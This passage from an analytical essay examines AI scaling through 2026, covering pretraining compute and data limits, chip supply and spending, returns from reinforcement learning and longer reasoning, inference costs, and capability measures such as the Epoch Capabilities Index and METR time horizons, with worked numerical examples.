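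Ord and Nesov agree on much, since Ord mostly discusses practical benefits and Nesov mostly discusses loss and hardware. They differ on what high running costs mean. Ord counts the fact that companies cannot afford to serve very large models as part of the stall in pretraining, not as an excuse for it.

In November 2026, OpenAI published rare evidence on loss: a chart of how well its base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an internal model, predict code they had not trained on (Raschka, 2026). Prediction kept improving, and Raschka, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes this as confirmation that pretraining has not levelled off.

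The chart shows that OpenAI's base models are still getting better at next-token prediction. But, as Raschka notes with regret, its horizontal axis shows dates rather than computation. The gains could come from larger training runs, better data or better methods, so the chart cannot show whether the scaling law still holds. It also covers only code, and models may be improving more slowly on other text.

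### The pause and the larger runs that followed

Laboratories held back on pretraining for a while. Each new GPT model had used about 100 times the computation of the previous one, and at that rate GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations. But GPT-5 used less pretraining than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI estimates reported by the publication Transformer.

You's explanation is mostly about chips. He estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ operations would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments, and reasoning training offered similar gains with far less compute. The chips were also in different places, and OpenAI had already had to spread GPT-4.5's training over several clusters because no single one was large enough.

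Final training runs are a small part of what developers spend on research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, and only about 10% of that on the final runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. A laboratory can therefore enlarge its biggest run for some time by moving chips from other work, if it thinks the result will be worth it.

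Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 on the ECI in November 2025, almost three points above the previous best. Altman responded by declaring a "code red" and moving staff and computing power to ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). If Nesov is right about Gemini 3 Pro's size, it showed that more pretraining improves a model when the developer adds reasoning training, which GPT-4.5 had lacked. It is not possible to tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

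Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By the company's measurements, its models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year, and with Mythos the rate rose to between 29 and 67, depending on when the new trend is assumed to start. Outsiders suspected a much larger pretraining run and guessed, from Anthropic's available computing power, that it used about 10²⁷ operations. A run of that size would roughly match the long-term growth of training compute, so it would not by itself explain a jump above the trend. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and kept the details secret.

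OpenAI also went back to building new base models. In April 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-5.5 "a new base" and "a new pre-train", as *GPT 6* records. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5 at its Stargate site in Texas, but "trained" could mean pretraining, reinforcement learning or both.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI said it came from the company's largest training run, on more than 100,000 processors, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Epoch AI had forecast that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. The announcement fits that forecast, but OpenAI did not say how much of the run was pretraining.

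According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*, a Chinese news report, a July 2026 memo by the research firm SemiAnalysis said that OpenAI had overcome its pretraining problems and was working on a much larger model, code-named Doug. SemiAnalysis also believes that the models from o1 to the early GPT-5 series were all built on base models from the GPT-4o era. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If it is true, nearly two years of progress at OpenAI came mostly from training after pretraining, and we can infer little from it about what larger base models could have achieved.

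### How much text is left

At 20 tokens per parameter, the best model for 10²⁷ operations has 2.9 trillion parameters and needs 58 trillion tokens. The amount of text grows only with the square root of the computation, so ten times the budget requires about three times the text:

| Operations | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 58 trillion |
| 10²⁸ | 183 trillion |
| 10²⁹ | 577 trillion |

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that public human-written text totals about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and that developers would use it all up between 2026 and 2032. The largest training run possible with 300 trillion tokens, at the ideal ratio of tokens to parameters, would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach that scale about two years after their first run of 10²⁷ operations.

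*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that this ratio does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers therefore often train a smaller model on far more text, because it will be cheaper to run. However, Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the ideal number of tokens per parameter was lower for high-quality data.

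Developers can also train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) measured how quickly this stops helping, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. If a model reads U different tokens and then repeats all of them r times, the training is worth about as much as

U · [1 + 15 · (1 − e^(−r/15))]

fresh tokens. Reading everything four times is worth 3.7 times the original text, so almost nothing is lost. Ten readings are worth 7.8 times the original, and no number of readings can be worth more than 16 times. Four readings of 300 trillion tokens would therefore be worth over 1,000 trillion, enough for a run of more than 10²⁹ operations, if the formula still holds for models thousands of times larger than those in the experiments.

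Synthetic data, text that models write for training, gave poor early results. OpenAI staff said in 2024 that pretraining Orion on such text made it too similar to earlier models. This is unsurprising because a model cannot supply facts it never learned. But it can write new proofs and programs, and a checker can remove the wrong ones, so synthetic data is more promising for mathematics and code than for facts such as birthdays or local history.

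The scaling law could still hold if text ran short. If D stops growing, the data penalty stops falling, and a larger model can only reduce the size penalty. With 1.4 trillion tokens, for example, even an infinitely large model would have a predicted loss of 1.892, higher than that of the 700-billion-parameter model in the first table.

### Chips and money

The compute used in the largest training runs for language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The largest known run on its list is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Ord's figure is lower, at less than threefold, because he looked at the models that developers deploy as their best. By the estimates he used, OpenAI's leading model at the end of 2025 had used only about twice as much training compute as the original GPT-4.

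Chip supply is growing more slowly than the computing used in the largest training runs. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown were not statistically significant, and the data did not yet include sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips. A tenfold increase takes two and a half years at 2.5-fold annual growth, compared with 17 months at fivefold growth.

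For now, developers can increase training compute faster than the chip supply grows by concentrating more chips in one place and using them for longer. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But developers don't want to wait years for a run to finish while chips and methods improve, and Epoch AI warns that runs may stop getting longer, which could slow growth in training compute after 2027.

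Spending has grown quickly too. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its computing costs are growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's are growing threefold. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so they would have to borrow or use savings to keep spending at that rate.

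Nesov expects the models of 2028 to 2030 to use perhaps 900 times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. He thinks growth in compute will slow after that unless AI companies begin to earn something like a trillion dollars a year. This financial limit would apply even if the scaling law held perfectly. According to the refitted formula, a 900-fold increase in compute would remove about 70% of GPT-4's loss above the floor, provided that the training text doesn't run out.

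### Which abilities still depend on pretraining

Lower loss is useful only if it makes models more capable. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, examined this link using about 7,000 models and six benchmarks. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of finished models exceed. These scores show roughly how well a base model can perform after good post-training.

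On every benchmark, the boundary rises with compute along an S-shaped curve. Zhang and colleagues fitted the curves to older models and tested them on newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, which cover knowledge, science questions and general reasoning, the share of newer models under the curve was within two percentage points of the expected share. Better training methods had therefore done little to raise the best scores at a given level of compute. Mathematics was the clear exception, because newer models repeatedly scored above the old boundary.

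| Best scores for models with 13 billion parameters (%) | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (competition problems) | 3 | 94 |
| MMLU-Pro (mostly knowledge) | 15 | 52 |

Small models can now solve most of these mathematics problems but still know much less than large ones. A method for solving equations takes up little room in a network, while thousands of separate facts take up a lot. Base models score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics. Pretraining seems to supply most of the knowledge, and later training seems to supply much of the skill in using it.

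These results only partly support Ord's claim that pretraining has become less valuable. A developer can now get by with a much smaller model than before for mathematics, but there is still no good substitute for scale when it comes to knowledge. The benchmarks are fairly easy by current standards, and most of the models have public weights, so the study is weaker evidence about the hardest tasks and the leading laboratories.

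Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who used to lead Cohere's research lab, made a broader case against relying on scale in 2025. Zhang and colleagues summarise her as arguing that the relationship between size and ability is becoming less predictable, and that bigger models are not reliably better. In Epoch AI's scores, some smaller models beat much larger, older ones. Llama 3-8B scores 116.3, while Falcon-180B, released seven months earlier and more than 20 times as large, scores 111.7. Gemma 4 31B scores 142.4, compared with 129.0 for Llama 3.1-405B from 2024.

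The number of parameters is arguably a poor measure of scale, because a model with 13 billion parameters that trains on 30 trillion tokens uses four times as much computation as Chinchilla. But computation doesn't explain why Falcon scored lower than Llama 3-8B, though the uncertainty ranges of their scores overlap. Although Falcon trained on fewer tokens (about 3.5 trillion, compared with about 15 trillion for Llama 3-8B), it used roughly five times as much computation.

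A better reply is that Hooker's comparisons mix scale with progress in data and methods. Within one developer's generation of models, size usually helps. Llama 2 scores 98.4 with 7 billion parameters, 105.6 with 13 billion and 113.6 with 70 billion. Llama 3.1 scores 115.4 with 8 billion, 125.5 with 70 billion and 129.0 with 405 billion. Inkling is an exception, having scored slightly below Inkling-Small in July 2026. Zhang and colleagues found that base models with more compute often score lower than those with less, but that the boundary for finished models rises consistently with compute.

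Hooker is therefore right that a developer cannot rely on size alone, and that a well-made small model can beat a large one from a year or two earlier. More recently, Grok 4 scored 146.9 after a record training run, and GPT-5 beat it a month later with 150.0. But these comparisons don't rule out that the better model would have improved further if its developer had made it larger. Small models may also owe some of their ability to large ones, because developers often train them on text written by larger models.

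## Returns from reinforcement learning and longer thinking

DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) for the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was only 3.75% of the computation used for pretraining. But R1-Zero's long chains of thought made it more expensive to use. Developers who want better results can now add more reinforcement learning, or use more inference compute by letting a model think for longer or make more attempts at each question.

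### Why a straight line can mean steeply rising costs

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published a chart showing the model's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rising with inference compute in one panel and with reinforcement learning in the other. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic. OpenAI removed the numbers from them, but each seems to cover a hundredfold range. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives Ord's reading of the chart, in which 100 times as much inference compute raises accuracy from about 20% to about 80%.

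The points lie close to a straight line. Sixty percentage points over two tenfold increases means that every extra 10 points multiplies the computation by about 2.15:

| Accuracy | Computation per question | Added for the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | |
| 30% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 22 | 12 |
| 70% | 46 | 25 |
| 80% | 100 | 54 |

The last 10 points require 46 times the resources of the first 10, although both cover the same distance on the chart. On a linear axis, the line would rise fast and then flatten.

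In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord warns that a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis is hard to tell apart from the result of brute force. Suppose a test has four questions, which a model gets right on 50%, 5%, 0.5% and 0.05% of its attempts, and a checker picks out any correct answer. The expected score is 14% with one attempt per question, 36% with 10, 61% with 100 and 85% with 1,000. These scores also form a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis, although the model has not become any better at reasoning. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, but the chart alone could not show it.

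### Ord's case that most gains come from longer thinking

Reinforcement learning might improve a model's answers at a given length, or it might mainly teach the model to use longer answers well. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, tried to separate the two effects for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early reasoning model from Anthropic. He plotted its accuracy against the number of tokens it wrote, drew a line through the points, and then added the model's presumed starting point, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The vertical gap between that model and the line is how much training improved accuracy when both models write the same number of tokens. The rest of the improvement comes from writing up to 30 times as many tokens.

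| Gain in percentage points | At equal length | From longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Two researchers at Epoch AI had earlier put the split at about half and half. They compared the base model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched off, but Sonnet still wrote about twice as much as the base model. Ord's method corrects for this difference in length.

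These shares are easy to misread, because most of the second column also depends on reinforcement learning. The older model would probably have gained little from 30 times as many tokens, since it hadn't been trained to use them. Ord accepts this. His main point is that a developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, but pays for longer thinking every time someone asks a question.

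Ord also argues that reinforcement learning scales poorly. In the other panel of OpenAI's chart, 100 times as much training raises accuracy only from about 33% to about 66%. The line is roughly half as steep as the one for longer thinking, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. One plausible reason is that the reward carries little information. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, while in reinforcement learning a 10,000-token response may receive only a single mark of right or wrong.

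Such steep increases were affordable at first because developers started from almost nothing. DeepSeek's figure of 3.75% shows how quickly that changes. The table gives the total cost of training if pretraining costs 1:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0375 | 1.04 | |
| 0.375 | 1.38 | 1.3 times |
| 3.75 | 4.75 | 3.5 times |
| 37.5 | 38.5 | 8.1 times |

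The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning computation raises the total cost of training by only about 33%, but the third raises it nearly tenfold. Ord therefore considers the gains partly a one-time boost. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning had used about as much computation as pretraining, so xAI may already have passed the stage where such increases add little to the total cost. Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind.

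Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning makes harder tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs. It gives much less weight to the figure of 10,000, which depends on slopes read from a few points on an axis without numbers. Ord found a similar slope in a later chart for o3, but both charts come from OpenAI and date from a time when reinforcement learning was such a small part of the training budget that the company had little reason to make it efficient.

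### A training curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta or at universities, measured the returns directly. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They set aside 1,000 problems and recorded how often the model solved them as training went on. An S-shaped curve fitted the results better than the power laws used for pretraining:

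R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the success rate after C units of computation, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. Take an invented model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%:

| Computation, as a multiple of C_mid | Success rate with B = 1 | Success rate with B = 2 |
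|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 56.4% | 59.6% |
| 100 | 59.6% | 60% |

Doubling B gets the model to 59.6% with a tenth of the computation, but no value of B takes it past 60%. A straight stretch like the one in OpenAI's chart would be the middle of such a curve.

Some choices raised the ceiling. Computing the network's final scores with more precise numbers raised it from 52% to 61%, because small rounding differences between the software that writes responses and the software that trains on them had been disturbing the updates. A different loss function, larger batches and a limit of 32,000 tokens per response instead of 14,000 also raised it. A much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the small one after a sixth as much reinforcement learning. Other choices mostly changed how fast the model improved, such as how to normalise the rewards, or whether the processors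 that write responses keep running while others update the model.

The division is not entirely clear-cut. Once the researchers had combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, undoing any one of them barely changed the ceiling. Several of these choices probably reduce the same instabilities, so one can compensate for the loss of another. The fitted ceilings also differed by about two percentage points between repeated runs of the same recipe.

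Their largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half closely. Such forecasts can help a developer choose which method to use for a large run, but this one covered only a doubling of computation, a short distance on a logarithmic axis. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted similar curves to their own training runs and found the forecasts more reliable for some kinds of problems than for others.

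A ceiling is a worse prospect for reinforcement learning than Ord's straight line, which keeps rising. But the formula holds only for a fixed model and set of problems, and a developer can start from a larger base model, allow longer responses or collect new problems. The first requires more pretraining and the second more inference, so reinforcement learning works best alongside them and is a poor substitute for either. ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, DeepSeek's method, which supports Epoch AI's view that better algorithms can improve the returns Ord measured.

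No leading laboratory has published a curve like this for its current models. GPT-5.5 scores about 10 points higher than GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but OpenAI also gave it a new base model, so the gain doesn't show whether reinforcement learning was still improving the models.

### New ability, or better use of an old one

A model that solves more problems after reinforcement learning may have learned something new, or it may have become more likely to do what it could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has two problems and training changes the chance of success on each attempt as follows:

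| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt, but the base model does better with 128 because it very probably solves both problems at least once, while the trained model can no longer solve the second.

Yue and colleagues found this crossing repeatedly in open models trained on mathematics, programming and questions about images. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. They checked by hand that the base models weren't just guessing. Of six very hard AIME problems that a base model had answered correctly at least once, five had at least one answer with sound reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as practised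 then, makes good reasoning more frequent but doesn't extend the range of problems a model can solve beyond that of its base. Training on text from a stronger model did widen that range.

Longer training may give a model solution strategies that its base model did not have. Khatri and colleagues cite the ProRL project, which reported such strategies after training a model with only 1.5 billion parameters for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks.

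Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes in one study. They trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems and gave it up to 1,024 attempts at each test question. On mathematics, they usually saw the result Yue and colleagues had described. On BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming problems, pass@1024 rose or fell depending on whether the training data also included 5,000 coding problems.

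They also used a language model to sort the answers by method. The base model used 3.24 different methods per question on average, and the trained model used 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method found in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming task, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is much faster.

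A method's absence from 16 base-model samples is weak evidence that training created it. If the base model used binary search in 2% of its answers, 16 samples would miss it 72% of the time. A higher pass@1024 doesn't prove that the model learned a new method either. Raising the chance of success from 0.01% to 1% per attempt takes pass@1024 from 10% to almost 100%, even though the base model could already solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that changing how often a network picks each method can by itself widen or narrow coverage.

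So the evidence favours sharpening as the main effect of short training runs on small models. But sharpening can still produce results that the base model would never reach in practice. If a problem has 20 steps and training raises the chance of getting each one right from 10% to 90%, the trained model solves the whole problem 12% of the time, while the base model would need about 10²⁰ attempts. Yue and colleagues themselves note that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. For long tasks, a solution can therefore be "already in the base model" even if the model would almost never produce it.

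### What a task costs

Longer thinking raises the cost of each answer, but the cost of reaching a given level of ability has fallen quickly. Epoch AI reports that in April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell roughly threefold. Models need fewer tokens partly because they are trained to reason more concisely and partly because they do more work per token. GPT-6 Astra's large gains on tests without any written reasoning also suggest that models are doing more work per token.

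Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 per question with one of OpenAI's o3 models. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question. The decline is steepest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to less than 5-fold a year two years later. Benchmarks may exaggerate the decline, since small models that learn from large ones tend to do especially well on them.

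Buyers do not necessarily pay less, however. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index from more than 21,000 posted prices. For models of equal quality, the price per token roughly halved in a year. The price per completed task stopped falling over the period Zhu could measure, because reasoning models used more tokens as fast as tokens became cheaper. Zhu's decline is much slower than Roodman and Bye's, probably in part because Roodman and Bye follow only the cheapest model at each score, while the index covers the wider market. The index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changes the ranking of models, but it shifts the yearly price change by 0.49 log points, compared with a total decline of 0.73.

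Cost per task can also rise because the tasks have become bigger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes comparing the cost with what a human would charge for the same work. If one model spends $5 on a job worth $100 and its successor spends $40 on a job worth $800, the cost is eight times as high but still 5% of the human cost. Ord's worry would apply if that percentage kept rising. The percentage is tiny in at least one case, since Astra's physics calculations cost under $3 each and would take an expert up to a day.

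### Whether computing capacity is running short

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that, at the end of 2025, the world's newest Nvidia chips could generate about 20 billion tokens per second with prompts of 8,000 tokens if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, which long agent sessions can easily reach, they could generate only 500 million per second, because attention takes more resources in longer contexts. If all software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as some staff at Apple and Meta, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second.

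Epoch AI estimated that this capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand around tenfold. Li later found, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Even if capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, tenfold growth in demand would double demand relative to supply each year. Some users' consumption is growing faster still. Emberson reports, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, that the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month. That pace can't last long, since it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year.

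The limit already seems to affect the largest models. By May 2026, Anthropic had cut users' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times. Progress at a fixed price continues despite such a shortage, because smaller models soon match what the largest ones could do. The shortage mostly affects who can use the best models and how long those models can think. New hardware will also add much more capacity. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, with the supply of fast memory as the main constraint on production.

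## What capability trends from 2023 to 2026 show

Developers have increased pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute at the same time, and the scores of the best models reflect all three. Models released years apart are hard to compare because, as Epoch AI notes, benchmarks tend to max out within one to three years. Tests that challenged GPT-4 in 2023 are now too easy to be informative, and GPT-4 would have scored near zero on those that challenge today's models.

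### One scale from many benchmarks

The ECI gets around this by linking benchmarks together. Epoch AI gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope · (ability − difficulty)))

A program then finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Take two invented benchmarks with a slope of 0.2, an easy one with a difficulty of 130 and a hard one with a difficulty of 150:

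| Ability | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 130 | 50% | 2% |
| 140 | 88% | 12% |
| 150 | 98% | 50% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 88% |

The two weakest models score almost the same on the hard test, as do the two strongest on the easy test. But a model with an ability of 140 gets an informative score on both, and scores from models like it show how much harder one test is than the other. Two models can therefore share a scale even if they have never taken the same test.

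Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In theory, equal differences in score should mean equal improvements. In the example, a 10-point gain multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 7.4, whatever the model's starting score. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

The index has the same weaknesses as its benchmarks. Developers can train for popular tests, and a specialised model can score low even if it excels in its own field. Old scores also change when Epoch AI refits the formula with new results. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, which had risen to 166 by late October.

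### Six points a year, then fourteen

Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the scores it had on 1 September 2026, using only models that set a record when they came out. Scores rose by about 6 points a year across the 10 non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and by about 14 points a year across the 13 reasoning models from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The reasoning line started in September 2024 almost 5 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the earlier rate.

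Progress seemed to have paused at the time of this fit, as no model had beaten the record of 162.5 that Fable 5 set twelve weeks earlier, on 9 June. The records of o1-mini and o1 had both lasted longer, though. The trend had since risen to about 165, and the record was just above the lower end (about 162) of the 90% prediction band for the next record-setting model. Some gap is expected, because a record always falls behind a rising trend until another model beats it.

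The pause ended that month, when GPT-6 Astra scored 166, almost exactly on the trend. By late October, Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The September line gives 168 for that date, so Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of it, at the top of the prediction band. Some of that lead may come from refitting, since Fable 5.1's score rose two points without any change to the model. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are the two models at the top of the index.

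A single score also hides differences between fields. Lee reports that the original GPT-6 Astra performed like a model with an overall score of 170 on mathematics benchmarks, a new record, but like one with a score of 164 on software engineering. Fable 5.1 had a lower overall score than Astra but reached 167 in software engineering.

### Eight curves for four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve for describing AI progress, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It fitted them to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks.

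A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so the researchers judged each curve by its forecasts. They fitted it to the data up to a given date, measured its error over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated. They also checked that more frequent releases were not making progress look faster than it was.

On three of the four measures, curves that allow acceleration predicted better than a single straight line. The best overall used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well. The choice affects forecasts, because two straight lines imply a single speed-up that is already over, while a quadratic or exponential curve implies that progress will keep getting faster.

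WeirdML showed no acceleration. In its tasks, a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers' recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected.

The three measures that did accelerate draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other areas. The study's data also cannot show whether reasoning tokens, heavier reinforcement learning or more inference compute contributed most to the acceleration, because all three arrived within a few months.

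### Task length as a yardstick

METR's time horizon is easier to picture than an ECI score, but also easier to misread. A 50% horizon of eight hours means that an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person eight hours. It does not mean that the agent can work alone for eight hours, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. The people METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average but have not seen the task before, so an eight-hour task is a day's work for a new contractor and could take much less time for someone who knows the project. The task must also be a single piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task.

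METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. By early 2026, its tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models well. METR (2026) enlarged the collection by 34% in January, and its new estimates for models released since 2024 implied roughly tenfold growth a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. But a month later Claude Opus 4.6 nearly saturated the larger collection, and its estimated horizon of 12 hours had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

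In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that month that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already looked much too low.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with far longer tasks. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still improving exponentially. If 5 ECI points still equal one doubling, the ECI trend of 14 points a year implies a doubling every 4.3 months, close to METR's January estimate. Both measures depend largely on programming, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be.

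Horizon estimates for individual models remain very uncertain. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to about 13 months of progress at tenfold growth a year.

### How much of the trend depends on the measurement

The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

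An error of this kind does not change the growth rate, because it multiplies every horizon by the same number. If all human times were twice as long as METR estimated, a rise from one hour to four would be a rise from two to eight, which is still two doublings. An error that depends on task length could change the growth rate. For example, METR may have had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and cause METR to underestimate growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the published data.

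Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal multiples of time mean equal progress. They analysed 26 AI systems on METR's 228 earlier tasks with a method that lets difficulty rise unevenly with the time humans need. They found that difficulty for AI is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

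Their method predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did, mostly for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these models, its horizon estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

But the critique doesn't undermine the trend, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not dispute the exponential growth. They also gave each AI system an ability score, without using release dates or converting the score into human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published estimates. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, which seems to have made its chart a good record of ability even where the number of minutes is wrong.

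They do warn that longer tasks might break the pattern. Difficulty could level off again somewhere beyond 30 hours, so that a small gain in ability would raise horizons sharply, or it could rise more steeply, so that even a large gain would barely raise them. METR added tasks that long a month later, so the new part of the chart needs the same check.

In some other fields, the time a task takes people is a poor predictor of whether an AI system will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies that found this, METR's own work on understanding videos and a separate study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

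### Work that is hard to score

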